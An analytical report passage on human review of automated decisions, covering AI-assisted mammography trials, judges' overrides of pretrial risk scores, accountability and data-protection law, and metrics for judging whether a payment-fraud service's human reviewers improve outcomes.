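MASAI counted readings but did not measure the time saved. Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, the reduction in readings in the interim analysis would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. The time saved is probably less than the 44% reduction in readings suggests, because consensus meetings were about as common in both groups and take longer than ordinary readings. An NHS study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, uses an average of 25 seconds for a single reading and 132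 seconds for one that settles a disagreement. With those times, the saving in MASAI would be about 40%. The readings avoided were also mostly easy ones, which take less time. In PRAIM, the median reading took 16 seconds for an examination tagged as normal, 30 seconds for one without a tag and 99 seconds for one in the safety net.

None of these figures measures how long a woman waits for her result. University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* says the approach in GEMINI could reduce that wait from 14 days to three. The three-day figure is probably a projection, since all the women in GEMINI received routine care.

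*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured waiting times at an American hospital that serves many uninsured patients. The researchers used an AI model only to decide whose images to read first, and it did not mark the images. On certain days, women with the highest scores could have their images read before they left the building and have any necessary further tests the same day. The researchers compared them with high-scoring women who attended on other days.

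| Median time from mammogram | Fast track | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| To screening result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| To completed further tests | 1.3 hours | 36 days |
| To biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |

Reading an image takes about a minute, so almost all of the usual three hours must be time in a queue. The software removed that wait for the women most likely to have cancer. It did not noticeably slow results for everyone else, because it flagged only 12.7% of women and only 100 joined the fast track. Enrolment depended on the day and the woman's consent, so the study was not randomised, but the choice of days is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

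Radiologists recalled 31% of the women on the fast track and 21.5% of the comparison group. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists were more willing to order further tests because the woman was already present. That can be reasonable under the cost rule, because less delay lowers the threshold for ordering a test. The detection rate was also higher on the fast track (six cancers among 100 women, compared with ten among 410), but that difference could be due to chance.

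### How judges override risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require bail. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. A widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), calculates its score from nine factors. The judge may follow the tool's recommendation or override it.

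When a judge follows the recommendation, the decision is the same as the machine's, so any improvement must come from the overrides. Assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. The same applies to the payment reviewers, who are right in 42 of the 51 changes they make each hour.

Courts are harder to assess because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers partly get around this by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive cases at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used this approach in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), a study of 62 judges. *Man and Machine*, a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that judges often overrode the recommendations and that a minority of them did better than the algorithm.

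The researchers then used case reports to collect details that the algorithm did not have. These details helped to predict the better judges' decisions, which suggests that those judges were using them. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but only some picked out the relevant facts. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only 62 judges.

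Inconsistency is another reason overrides fail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor. A model trained only to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their habits consistently.

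### The randomised trial of a pretrial score

Comparing judges can't show how they would have decided without a score. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first randomised field trial to test this, in which judges received the PSA in some cases but not in others. When judges had the PSA, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the rates of wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases, and the result was similar across race and gender.

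The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. If half the cases were in each group, a difference of up to about four percentage points in one of these outcomes could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect but does not rule out a modest one.

Part of the explanation may be that the PSA's recommendations were of little use to these judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA made more errors than judges working alone and recommended cash bail too often. Judges who saw the recommendations did about as well as judges who didn't, so they probably overrode many of the bad ones. The results also suggest that letting the PSA decide alone would have been worse than leaving the decisions to judges, with or without its advice.

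This seems to conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But their algorithm was a more flexible model trained on local data, and its gains were simulated. Overrides that improve on a simple score might worsen the decisions of a better model. There is therefore no general answer to whether people should be able to override an algorithm, even within one courthouse.

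### Why radiologists and judges differ

The scores used in breast screening and in courts differ in quality. In the interim MASAI results, the 7% of examinations with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Pretrial tools, given one defendant who goes on to offend or miss court and one who does not, rank the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score that weak leaves many serious cases in its low-risk group, so it is a poor basis for deciding who needs no human attention.

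Feedback is also better in screening than in courts. It is usually clear within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries eventually reveal many of the cancers that radiologists missed. Hernström and colleagues suggest that feedback from recalls may explain why the gain in detection grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial. Chance could also explain the growth, which depends on roughly 94 cancers against 59 among the last 26,000 women. Judges may learn that a released defendant was arrested again, but they never learn whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. In experiments, members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well when they learned the answer after each case, and considerably worse when they did not.

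Doctors can confirm a cancer by examining tissue, so they seldom dispute that it was present, even if they disagree about whether finding it helped the patient. Arrests are a much poorer measure of crime, because many offences go unreported and arrest numbers depend on policing. Sentencing judges may also have aims besides predicting risk, such as punishment and deterrence. A judge who jails a low-risk offender for a serious crime hasn't necessarily made a mistake, although a study of predictions would count it as one.

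The radiologists in MASAI had long practice at one narrow task. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with over two years' experience could read alone. A judge deciding bail, by contrast, must combine many kinds of evidence, and people tend to simplify such decisions. In one experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule using two factors best predicted the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants.

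People in both fields have information that the machine lacks. In MASAI, about 15% of recalls in the AI group followed symptoms that the women reported. In GEMINI, radiologists sometimes rejected the software's suggestion to recall, and over half of these rejections were because there was no notable change from earlier images. Symptoms and changes between images are specific facts with a known connection to cancer. Judges see a defendant's manner and hear expressions of remorse, which may inform their decisions or distract them.

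Automation bias seems to be a smaller problem in these studies than among the people who approved an agent's commands. Judges often rejected the software's recommendations, which became less influential in Virginia over time. Radiologists in MASAI recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group, although they had been told to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. Such frequent disagreement shows that people were not simply obeying the software, but not that they were right to disagree.

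### Lessons for other systems

The MASAI rule suggests that a service can vary the number of reviewers as well as which cases they review. Suppose one payment reviewer has approved a proposal that originally had a 25% chance of being wrong. At the usual catch and wrongful-overturn rates, the remaining risk is 9.5%, which is below the 12% threshold, so a second review would cost more than it saved. If the original risk was 40%, the remaining risk is 17%, and a second review is worthwhile. The original risk at which a second review becomes worthwhile is about 30%. This assumes that the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first, which is less likely if both read the same misleading summary.

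Payment review should also follow the order of events in the screening studies. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after a radiologist had formed an opinion, and in GEMINI two radiologists had finished before anyone saw the software's result. Payment reviewers could likewise decide before seeing the system's proposal, and receive a warning only if they disagreed with it on a payment where the system's confidence was very high. Such warnings appeared in under 1% of PRAIM examinations, few enough for radiologists to spend time on each. The rule would need testing, because the system can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and a reviewer might drop a correct objection after seeing the warning.

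The court studies provide a strong reason to assess reviewers individually, because an average can hide a few people who improve on the machine and many who don't. Each payment reviewer changes about 100 proposals in a 40-hour week. If the service later learns which changes were right, a week's changes are enough to distinguish a reviewer who is right 82% of the time from one who is right half the time. The service could then send the hardest payments to the first reviewer and find out what information the second is relying on, which may be comparable to an out-of-state address in a court case.

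## What makes a human decision accountable

Tracking each reviewer's results can show who improves on the machine's decisions, but not who should be held accountable when a decision turns out badly. The reviewer makes the final choice, but other people set the threshold, design the screen and decide how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour.

### Who answers to whom

Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Applying the definition requires specifying who answers to whom, for what, and with what possible consequences.

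A single mistake can involve several of these relationships. In the Austin school bus case, there are at least four:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remote agent | Waymo's supervisors | The answer "No" | Loss of certification until retrained |
| Waymo | The NTSB | How the car came to pass the bus | Published findings and safety recommendations |
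| Waymo | The US road safety regulator | Whether its cars are safe | A recall |
| Waymo | Senator Markey | How far its cars depend on remote staff | Bad publicity |

The first consequence is "instant decertification for mistakes", according to Waymo's reply to the senator, published with Interiano's. The agent therefore faces the narrowest question and probably the fastest penalty.

People can also feel accountable when nobody questions them. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and found that those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf. This suggests that feeling accountable affects how much people delegate. But the survey recorded preferences, so it can't show whether people who feel accountable catch more errors.

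### What a reviewer needs

It is fair to ask reviewers to justify a decision only if they could have formed reasons for it and acted on them. They need five things:

- Relevant information, because nobody can justify a judgement about facts that the screen left out.
- Competence, so that they know what the facts mean.
- Time to compare the facts with the system's proposal.
- Power to refuse. If a manager punishes refusals, or the system ignores them, the reviewer has no real choice.
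- A record. At 12 cases an hour, a payment reviewer handles about 1,900 more cases in the four weeks after a decision and is unlikely to remember it.

The next table applies these conditions to the payment service's four-minute review and to a two-second click that approves an agent's command.

| Condition | Four-minute payment review | Two-second click |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The payment and the customer's history | The text of the command, but often not its effects |
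| Competence | Trained fraud staff | Depends on the user |
| Time | Enough for most payments, too little for a complicated fraud | Enough to read about eight words |
| Power to refuse | Yes, unless targets discourage it | Yes, though refusing may stop the work |
| Record | Can include a reason | Usually only the click |

The four-minute review can meet all five conditions if the service arranges it well. The click usually gives the person too little information and time, but it can be enough when they already know the answer. For example, a customer whose bank asks "Did you just send £900 to your landlord?" can answer responsibly in two seconds.

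If payment reviewers spent an extra 20 seconds recording the reason for each decision, utilisation would rise from 80% to 87% and the mean wait for a reviewer from 15 seconds to about 43 seconds. The extra delay and staff time would cost about 56p a payment and raise the escalation threshold from 12% to just under 13%. That seems a modest amount to pay for decisions that someone can later explain. But if the escalation rate were already 4.8%, the same 20 seconds would give reviewers more work than they could handle.

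Managers control most of these conditions. Interiano reports that Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, though they can report fatigue without retaliation. At May Mobility, shifts last under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. If someone makes a mistake in the eleventh hour of a shift, whoever set the shift length should also be accountable for it.

### Blame without control

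When these conditions are missing, the nearest human operator may take the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts emphasised operator error, but a light on the control panel had misled the operators. The light showed that the control system had signalled a valve to close. The operators thought it meant the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open.

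The Austin case fits the idea only partly. The agent had good conditions for answering the question and made a real mistake, so it is reasonable to hold the agent accountable. But if the screen offered no way to express doubt, only "Yes" and "No", the people who designed it share the responsibility. Companies respond to such mistakes differently. Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its software or procedures. May Mobility turns the event into a training simulation and counsels the agent, but dismisses agents whose problems persist or are severe enough. Retraining or dismissing an agent does little to prevent the same mistake if the next agent faces the same confusing question.

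Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise how organisations describe human review before anything goes wrong. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language such as "human in the loop" that makes a system look safer without explaining what the person does. They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is any evidence of that effect. They also quote Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm.

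Wilson and colleagues point out that the law can encourage organisations to add a nominal reviewer, because some data protection rights apply only to decisions made without human involvement. This is a real risk, but people would still have some protection under data protection law, such as the general right to see their own data. Wilson and colleagues go too far in suggesting otherwise. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), which covers automated decisions in the UK, adds that many partly automated decisions remain subject to duties of transparency and human review.

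### Recording approvals against a named person

One proposed remedy is to attach a name to every approval. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system that registers each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. It handles an escalation as follows:

1. Software outside the agent's control compares each proposed action with written rules. The agent can't suppress an escalation or route around it.
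2. If the rules require human judgement, the responsible person receives an exact description of the action and of the authority behind it.
3. If that person approves, the system carries out that action and no other.
4. The system records the approval against the person's name.

Blycha and colleagues think approval through a chat service such as Slack is probably inadequate for high-risk or multi-party transactions. People can edit or delete messages, and a message doesn't establish that the sender had authority to approve the action.

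Their system would make careless approval traceable, but they acknowledge that it can't ensure careful judgement. It could even strengthen the moral crumple zone if it records who clicked but not why that person was clicking so fast. As a partial safeguard, the system responds to a flood of escalations by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. The record should also include the length of the queue, the reviewer's hours that day, what the screen displayed and who set the staffing level. The proposal still needs testing, and they list empirical validation as an open question.

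### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article.

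In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how Article 22 applies when a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that predict whether people will repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

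That judgment concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it doesn't directly settle how the law treats reviewers within a single firm. Its reasoning suggests that how often reviewers depart from the system's proposals would matter. The payment service's reviewers change 51 of 240 proposals an hour, or 21%, which is fair evidence that they do more than confirm what the system proposes. The other 5,760 payments receive fully automated decisions. If blocking one of them has a significant effect, such as making a house purchase fall through, the service must rely on one of the exceptions.

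The UK's old Article 22 was very similar, and Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes it as largely prohibiting such decisions. Its replacement, in *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025), has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make most significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

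The UK still requires meaningful human involvement in some significant decisions. It requires this for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, unless the person concerned explicitly consents or the decision meets narrow public-interest conditions. It also requires this for decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for using personal data for purposes such as preventing crime. A fraud-screening service that relied on this basis would need meaningful human involvement in every significant decision, so it has a reason to choose a different basis.

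The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision and allows ministers to add rules. LOTI and Shoosmiths interpret the requirement as review that is timely, competent and more than a token gesture. Under the weaker test for the intelligence services, a process is not entirely automated if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Approving a decision with a two-second click could pass that test but would probably fail the ordinary one if the reviewer had no chance to understand the case.

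### The EU AI Act

Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the application of these articles to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

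- Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes it.

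These duties closely match the five conditions for holding a reviewer fairly answerable, except that none explicitly covers time. "Support" could include enough staff to give each case proper attention, but an organisation could easily interpret it more narrowly.

Only one of these provisions explicitly requires people to review cases individually before anyone acts on them. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *Article 12* requires the system's logs to identify those people. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

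| Rule | Must a person review each case before it takes effect? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only for significant decisions outside the three exceptions |
| UK Act, section 80 | Only for some significant decisions, mainly those using sensitive data |
| AI Act, Article 12 | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification, with exemptions |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No |

None of these laws therefore requires human review of every automated decision. The AI Act's three articles also don't directly cover the two main examples in this report, cars and fraud checks. Cars come under Section B of Annex I, to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The amended Act leaves Article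 22 of the GDPR in place, so that article can still apply when a fraud check significantly affects someone.

### Deciding each case or answering for the system

In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the charity Public Law Project objects that the UK reform removes a right to meaningful human involvement in most significant decisions. A person who decides the case can notice circumstances that the rules don't cover, listen to objections before harm occurs and give reasons specific to that case.

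The law sometimes gives a particular official the power to decide. Blycha and colleagues describe *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case in which most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office did not record a decision. They reasoned that a decision requires an authorised officer to reach a conclusion through a mental process.

The alternative is to hold people accountable for how the whole system works. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues for this in military targeting. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. Any policy has to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders and designers should set that balance in advance, because a person under extreme pressure can't do so consistently. Operators would watch for signs that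 the whole system was failing. Everyone in the chain would be accountable, but an engineer who ignored known faults would face more serious consequences than one who made an honest mistake.

Santoro's argument is weaker when the operator has information that the system lacks, as radiologists do when a woman reports symptoms. Spreading accountability along a chain can also leave each person blaming the next, unless someone has a clear duty to answer for the outcome.

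Of the 87 wrong decisions that remain each hour in the payment service, reviewers can answer for only 27, the 18 they miss and the nine they introduce. The other 60 never reach them, so only the people responsible for the software and the threshold can answer for those. If people decided every payment, the service would need about 500 reviewers at the present utilisation and, at their usual error rates, would be left with far more wrong decisions. A named manager, good records and a quick appeal would serve most customers better.

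An appeal only helps people who know that something went wrong. A customer whose payment fails usually notices quickly, but someone who misses a job interview because software ranked their application low may never find out. The case for having a person decide beforehand is therefore stronger when errors are hard to notice or undo, and when personal circumstances matter. It also depends on the reviewer having enough time and authority to change the software's decision rather than just approve it.

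Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, shows why both kinds of accountability matter. Blycha and colleagues note that restitution, compensation and a Royal Commission followed. An official who examined each debt might have noticed that some were implausible. But officials told to use the same averaging method would have repeated its errors, and only the people in charge of the method could stop its use.

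### What seven driverless-vehicle companies withheld

Outsiders need figures about a whole system to hold a company accountable for it. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff assist their vehicles and in what share of sessions human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. His office reported that all seven refused to disclose even how often their staff intervene.

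Their replies, published with Interiano's, gave different reasons. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. Aurora said the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but did not give the total number of interactions.

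Waymo has the numbers because it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. It argued that the count alone is a poor measure of the software, because the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only the count, but it doesn't apply to publishing the share of sessions in which a person changed the plan. Commercial secrecy is also a better reason to withhold detailed figures from competitors than from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

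In Bovens's terms, the senator was a weak forum, since a letter can't compel answers. The senator's office also found that no federal standards govern remote assistance. The companies can examine their own staff much more closely. Aurora links every session to a staff member's unique ID, May Mobility adds each agent's proposals to the vehicle's log and records agents' screens, and Waymo logs and audits interactions. Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. That audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but the public can't learn from it how often the cars need help or how often the help is wrong.

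### Signs that an outsider can check

An auditor can test accountability by choosing some past decisions at random and asking the organisation to account for them. Four signs are fairly easy to check:

| Sign | What the auditor asks for | Evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A named decider | The person who answers for this decision | A shared login, or "the system decided" |
| A decision that someone can reconstruct | The proposal, software version, threshold and information on the screen at the time | A log that contains only the outcome |
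| Reasons | Facts about this case that the affected person could dispute | The same sentence on every refusal |
| Time to redress | The time from a wrong decision to its correction | Figures only for the first reply to a complaint |

If the auditor chose 50 of the payment service's decisions, only about two would have gone to a reviewer. For the rest, the named person would have to be whoever was responsible for the software or the threshold. Reconstructing those decisions would also require knowing the threshold in force at the time, because a service that adjusts its threshold as the queue changes may treat identical payments differently an hour apart.

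Organisations should measure the time to redress from when the wrong decision takes effect. Suppose a service blocks a customer's payment by mistake. The customer notices a day later and complains, gets a reply within ten minutes, and has the payment released two days after that. The service could report a ten-minute response even though the payment was blocked for three days. Organisations should also report the slowest corrections as well as the median, since a few people may wait far longer than the rest.

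## Measuring whether human review is worth its delay

Even if the payment service names someone who answers for every decision, it may not know whether its reviewers improve those decisions. To find out, it has to compare the reviewers' decisions with what the software would have done alone, and compare both with the truth. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, judges oversight by whether it reduces harm, including the risks that human intervention introduces. The service also has to count the harm caused by the delay.

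### The minimum record

| What the service saves | When |
|---|---|
| The software's proposal, its estimated risk and the threshold in force | Before a reviewer opens the case |
| The times when the case arrives, joins the queue, reaches a reviewer, gets a decision and takes effect | As each happens |
| The final decision, and whether a reviewer, the software or the fallback made it | When it takes effect |
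| The case's chance of random selection for an audit or trial | At selection |
| The truth, with its source and date | Days or months later |

The service must save the proposal first because a database that stores only a payment's current status would erase it. A payment that a reviewer kept from being wrongly blocked would then look the same as one the software released correctly.

With separate times, a manager can see whether payments are slow because they wait for a reviewer or because reviews take long.

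The true outcome is usually the last data to arrive, because cardholders may take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes waiting 60 days for disputes before using a month's payments to train or test a model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this interval the "blind period" and warns that fraudsters can change their methods while their payments still look normal. Until the evidence arrives, the record should list the outcome as unknown, because an undisputed payment may still be fraudulent.

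### The measures and the net value

| Measure | Calculation | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among unescalated cases | Wrong decisions ÷ cases, from a random audit | 60 ÷ 5,760, or about 1% |
| Error rate among escalated cases | Wrong proposals ÷ cases, then wrong final decisions ÷ cases | 25% before review, 11.25% after |
| Catch rate | Wrong proposals corrected ÷ wrong proposals reviewed | 42 ÷ 60, or 70% |
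| Wrongful-overturn rate | Correct proposals made wrong ÷ correct proposals reviewed | 9 ÷ 180, or 5% |
| Response time | 95th and 99th percentiles, for all cases and for escalated ones | For all cases, 0.2 seconds and over four minutes |
| Share past the deadline | Escalated cases that no reviewer opened in time ÷ escalated cases | Under 0.1%, with a six-minute deadline |
| Net value | Value of errors prevented − staff cost − delay cost | £2,190 an hour |

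Reviewers correct 42 errors an hour and introduce 9, a net reduction of 33 errors, worth £3,300. The 20 reviewers cost £30 an hour each, or £600 in total, including their idle time. Customers with escalated payments wait a combined 17 hours for each hour of review, which costs £510 at £0.50 a minute. The net benefit of review is therefore £2,190 an hour.

The cost of a minute of waiting is the least certain of these figures, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The net value of review stays positive until that cost reaches about £2.65.

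The total can be positive even when some reviews lose money. Escalating another 240 payments an hour, each with a 5% risk of error, would lose £1,260, but the total would still be above £900. The service should therefore calculate net value separately for each band of estimated risk.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of staff time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. The system that needed more review may have done so because its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

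### Approval, override and agreement rates

Organisations can easily collect approval, override and agreement rates because none of them requires the truth. For the same reason, none of them measures benefit. Suppose two teams each review the same 240 payments, 60 of which have wrong proposals:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 189 (79%) | 189 (79%) |
| Proposals changed | 51 (21%) | 51 (21%) |
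| Errors corrected | 42 | 12 |
| Errors introduced | 9 | 39 |
| Wrong decisions left | 27 | 87 |

Team A and Team B approve, override and agree with the software equally often, but Team A removes more than half of the errors and Team B adds 27. Setting a target override rate would not help either, because perfect reviewers would change 25% of these proposals, and so would a team that changed 60 at random. A falling override rate may mean that the software has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

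*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also cautions that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends examining individual cases alongside the numbers. Agreement with the software is no better a measure. In the trial of pretrial software, judges followed its advice 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't change significantly. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests, so an approval may reflect a test result rather than a person's own check.

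Accuracy can mislead when some errors are worse than others. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested three professional fraud analysts on past payments from an online retailer. The retailer's software approved low-risk payments, rejected high-risk ones and sent the rest to people for review. About 15% of these were fraudulent.

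Analysts who saw the software's risk score were right 82.2% of the time, compared with 76.6% without it, and took 51 seconds a payment instead of 79. But the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions hardly changed, at 8.9% with the score and 9.5% without. The score mainly helped analysts avoid blocking genuine payments, but the retailer lost much more from each missed fraud than from each genuine payment blocked.

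Approving every payment would have been correct about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were. But under the study's cost assumptions, it would have lost the retailer roughly 13% of possible revenue if fraudulent and genuine payments were similar in size. On accuracy alone, the retailer would have had reason to dismiss its analysts, even though they were reducing its losses.

The analysts' confidence was an equally poor guide. Explanations of the risk score made them more confident and slower but did not significantly reduce losses. Explanations built from random or irrelevant details worked about as well as real ones. The analysts saw payments first without scores, then with scores, then with explanations, so practice may explain some of the increase in speed when scores were added.

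### Choosing the limit on delay first

The service should define unacceptable delay before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who learns that the slowest payments take nine minutes can choose a limit of ten.

A deadline suits harm that comes all at once, such as a house purchase falling through, while a cost per minute suits harm that builds gradually, as when more and more customers give up. The service could estimate that cost by recording how many customers cancel as their waits lengthen.

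A service should often use both a penalty for each minute of delay and a deadline. If it uses only the penalty, saving many customers a little time can outweigh a very long wait for one. If it uses only the deadline, it has no reason to answer in one minute when five would also meet the deadline.

A deadline also needs a limit on how often it can be missed. Suppose the payment service allows at most 1% of escalated payments to wait more than six minutes for a reviewer. At its usual escalation rate of 4%, fewer than 0.1% would wait that long, but if the rate rose to 4.8%, about 24% would.

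### Outcomes that nobody sees

The service never observes whether a blocked payment would have been fraudulent, and when it releases a payment without review, it usually learns of an error only if someone complains. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper that uses bail decisions as an example, named this difficulty.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a small-loan company that wanted to test an AI system on its past decisions. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right. But when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record.

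Researchers can't safely assume that blocked payments were fraudulent as often as released ones with the same risk score, because a reviewer might have blocked a payment after hearing something odd on the phone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why the equivalent assumption fails in court, where judges may jail people because of facts that the data don't include. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when such information is hidden, researchers can get only partial answers unless they add further assumptions.

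The gap also affects published tests. The benchmark in *SR-Fraud* (2026) contains 16,140 payments, all allowed by earlier checks. It can test whether a new system finds fraud that those checks missed, but not whether the system would release genuine payments that they wrongly blocked. *SR-Fraud* limits its conclusions to these payments.

Manapat's remedy is to release a small random share of the payments that the software would normally block. In one example, the software processes a million payments and gives 100,000 of them a score high enough to block. The company releases 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are probably fraudulent and 20,000 genuine. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments have low scores and go through. The software therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

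The company can reduce its losses by releasing many payments just above the cut-off and very few of the most suspicious, but this makes the estimates less stable. If it releases one in 10,000 of the most suspicious payments, each released payment counts as 10,000 in the calculation. Stripe's early estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period they covered. Fraudsters retry blocked cards, so the random draw should apply to a whole checkout session rather than to each attempt.

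Without some random selection, the software may also stop learning. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted risk. The results suggest that these insurers may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims they investigate. When every claim had some chance of investigation, in proportion to its predicted risk, the model appeared to learn correctly. The simulations don't show how much money real insurers lose this way.

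### Random audits

A random audit is the most direct way to find errors among the payments that no person reviewed. If n is the number of audited decisions and p the error rate, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Auditing 1,000 decisions with a 1% error rate gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The audit would find only about ten errors, so an exact calculation gives a lopsided range of 0.5% to 1.8%. At those rates, the payment service's 5,760 unreviewed payments an hour would contain between 28 and 105 errors. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points would require auditing about 9,500 decisions.

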